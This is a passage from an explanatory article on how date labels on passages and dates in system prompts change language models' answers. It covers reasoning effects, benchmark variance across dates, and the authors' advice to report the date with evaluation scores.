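Qwen 3.5 lost 40.6 points without reasoning in the earlier test on these pages, which always took the most probable next token. This test chose tokens partly at random, so the drop from 40.6 to 30.1 is not an effect of reasoning. The fair comparison is between 30.1 and 11.1.

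Reasoning does not protect every model. Ministral 3, with 14 billion parameters, lost 13.1 points while reasoning, and Nemotron 3 Nano lost 51.8, falling from 65.2 to 13.5 percent. The researchers did not test either model with reasoning off, so Nemotron might have done even worse without it.

On Wikipedia pages, the swap barely changed the answers of two frontier models from 2026. The table shows the change in exact match with the later answer at high and low reasoning effort.

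| Model | Wikipedia, high | Wikipedia, low | Invented records, high | Invented records, low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 | 0.0 | −14.1 |

Memory of the right answer doesn't explain why these models resisted the label. Closed-book at high effort, GPT-6 Astra gave the later answer to 21.9 percent of the Wikipedia questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 to only 7.8 percent. Claude gave the older answer more often than the later one, 14.1 percent of the time. But with both versions in the prompt, it gave the exact older answer at most 1.6 percent of the time at either effort level. So Claude followed the newer text even though, when it remembered either answer, it more often remembered the older one.

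Claude's loss of 14.1 points on the invented records, an apparent exception, comes mostly from longer answers. When the older record had the question date, 220 of Claude's 256 answers exactly matched the newer record's answer. Another 14 gave the newer answer with extra words, 21 mentioned both answers, and only one gave the older answer alone. Exact match counts all 36 of these as wrong. When the newer record had the question date, every answer was an exact match, so the label did make Claude wordier and sometimes less definite.

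We can't tell whether these two models did well because they are stronger or because they reasoned. GPT-6 Astra can't be run without reasoning, and Claude Fable 5.1 always adjusts its own amount of reasoning. The Nemotron result suggests that reasoning alone isn't enough.

### The date in the system prompt

A date label can affect answers even when it isn't attached to a passage. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web and mobile apps give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. Many open models come with a chat template, a piece of code that formats the prompt, and some of these templates add today's date. The user usually doesn't see this date.

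Telling a model today's date often has little effect on its answers to questions about the present, though it should. Phan and Nguyen gave models the date as the result of a tool call or in an earlier turn, and with reasoning off, 69 to 99 percent of answers still named only the old Vietnamese province. Five of six models never used a date-lookup tool unless told to. The sixth used it for 29 percent of the questions and still gave the old province every time.

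One possible reason is that the date changes what a model says about the present without changing much else. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested this by asking models what year it was and by giving them openings such as "In 2027 there" to see whether a past or a future verb was more probable. Putting a year in the system prompt changed the stated year to the intended one in 94.6 percent of cases, but changed the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7 percent.

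Yet the same kind of date can change answers that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics, programming and translation, varying only the date in the system prompt across every day of 2024. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst day.

| Test | Average gap | Largest gap |
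| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice (three sets) | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

The gap between the best and worst of 365 days makes the effect look larger than it usually is. On MMLU, a set of general knowledge questions, the smaller Llama 3.1 model scored 2.1 points higher on its best day than on its worst. But its scores had a standard deviation of about half a point, so two typical days would differ by much less.

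The models also seem to have answered only 132 of the 1,319 questions in the full mathematics test, since eight of the nine published gaps are multiples of 1/132. A gap of 14.4 points would then be about 19 questions, and a larger test would probably have shown a smaller gap.

The date changes some answers. With the date fixed, the models gave identical answers on repeated runs. GPT-5.1 also got the same score each time Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated a test on the same date. But over one week in December 2025, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions varied by up to 4 points.

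No date was better than the others overall. For two models on the same test, a given date moved both scores above or both below their yearly averages 51 percent of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The date therefore acts like random noise that differs from model to model. It mostly affects low-confidence answers. The smaller Llama assigned an average probability of 84 percent to answers that stayed the same all year and 42 percent to those that changed.

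Asking this Llama model to reason step by step made its scores vary more with the date, whereas reasoning reduced Qwen 3.5's loss in the swap test. The two results are compatible. In the swap test, the prompt contains evidence that the label is misleading, and reasoning gives the model a chance to find it. A date in the system prompt of a mathematics problem is only irrelevant, and a longer answer has more places where a small change in wording can lead to a different result.

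Rewording the system prompt in six ways changed the Llama model's accuracy about as much as changing the date did, so the model may not be especially sensitive to the date. Unlike the wording, though, the date changes every day without anyone deciding to change it.

Average scores hide most of the effect of changing the date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six open models on four benchmarks with dates between 2024 and 2026. When one date was replaced with another, a median of 6.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong, but the score moved by a median of only 2.3 points because the switches largely cancelled out. The same happens with irrelevant text.

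Moving the date by a single day switched a median of 4.3 percent of the answers, about the same as changing the number of prompts processed at once, which switched 4.2 percent. Much larger losses required absurd dates. A search for harmful dates found one in the year 3846 that lowered the smaller Llama 3.1's score on its MMLU questions by 36.5 points. Under such dates, the Llama models often refused to answer and questioned the date instead.

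These changes matter for any experiment that compares answers question by question, such as one that asks each question closed-book and then again after a passage about coral reefs. If the two runs happen on different days, some answers may change because of the date and not the passage. None of the 11 evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default. Fixing it makes a run repeatable, but the result still depends on the date chosen, so Zahran and colleagues recommend reporting that date with the score.
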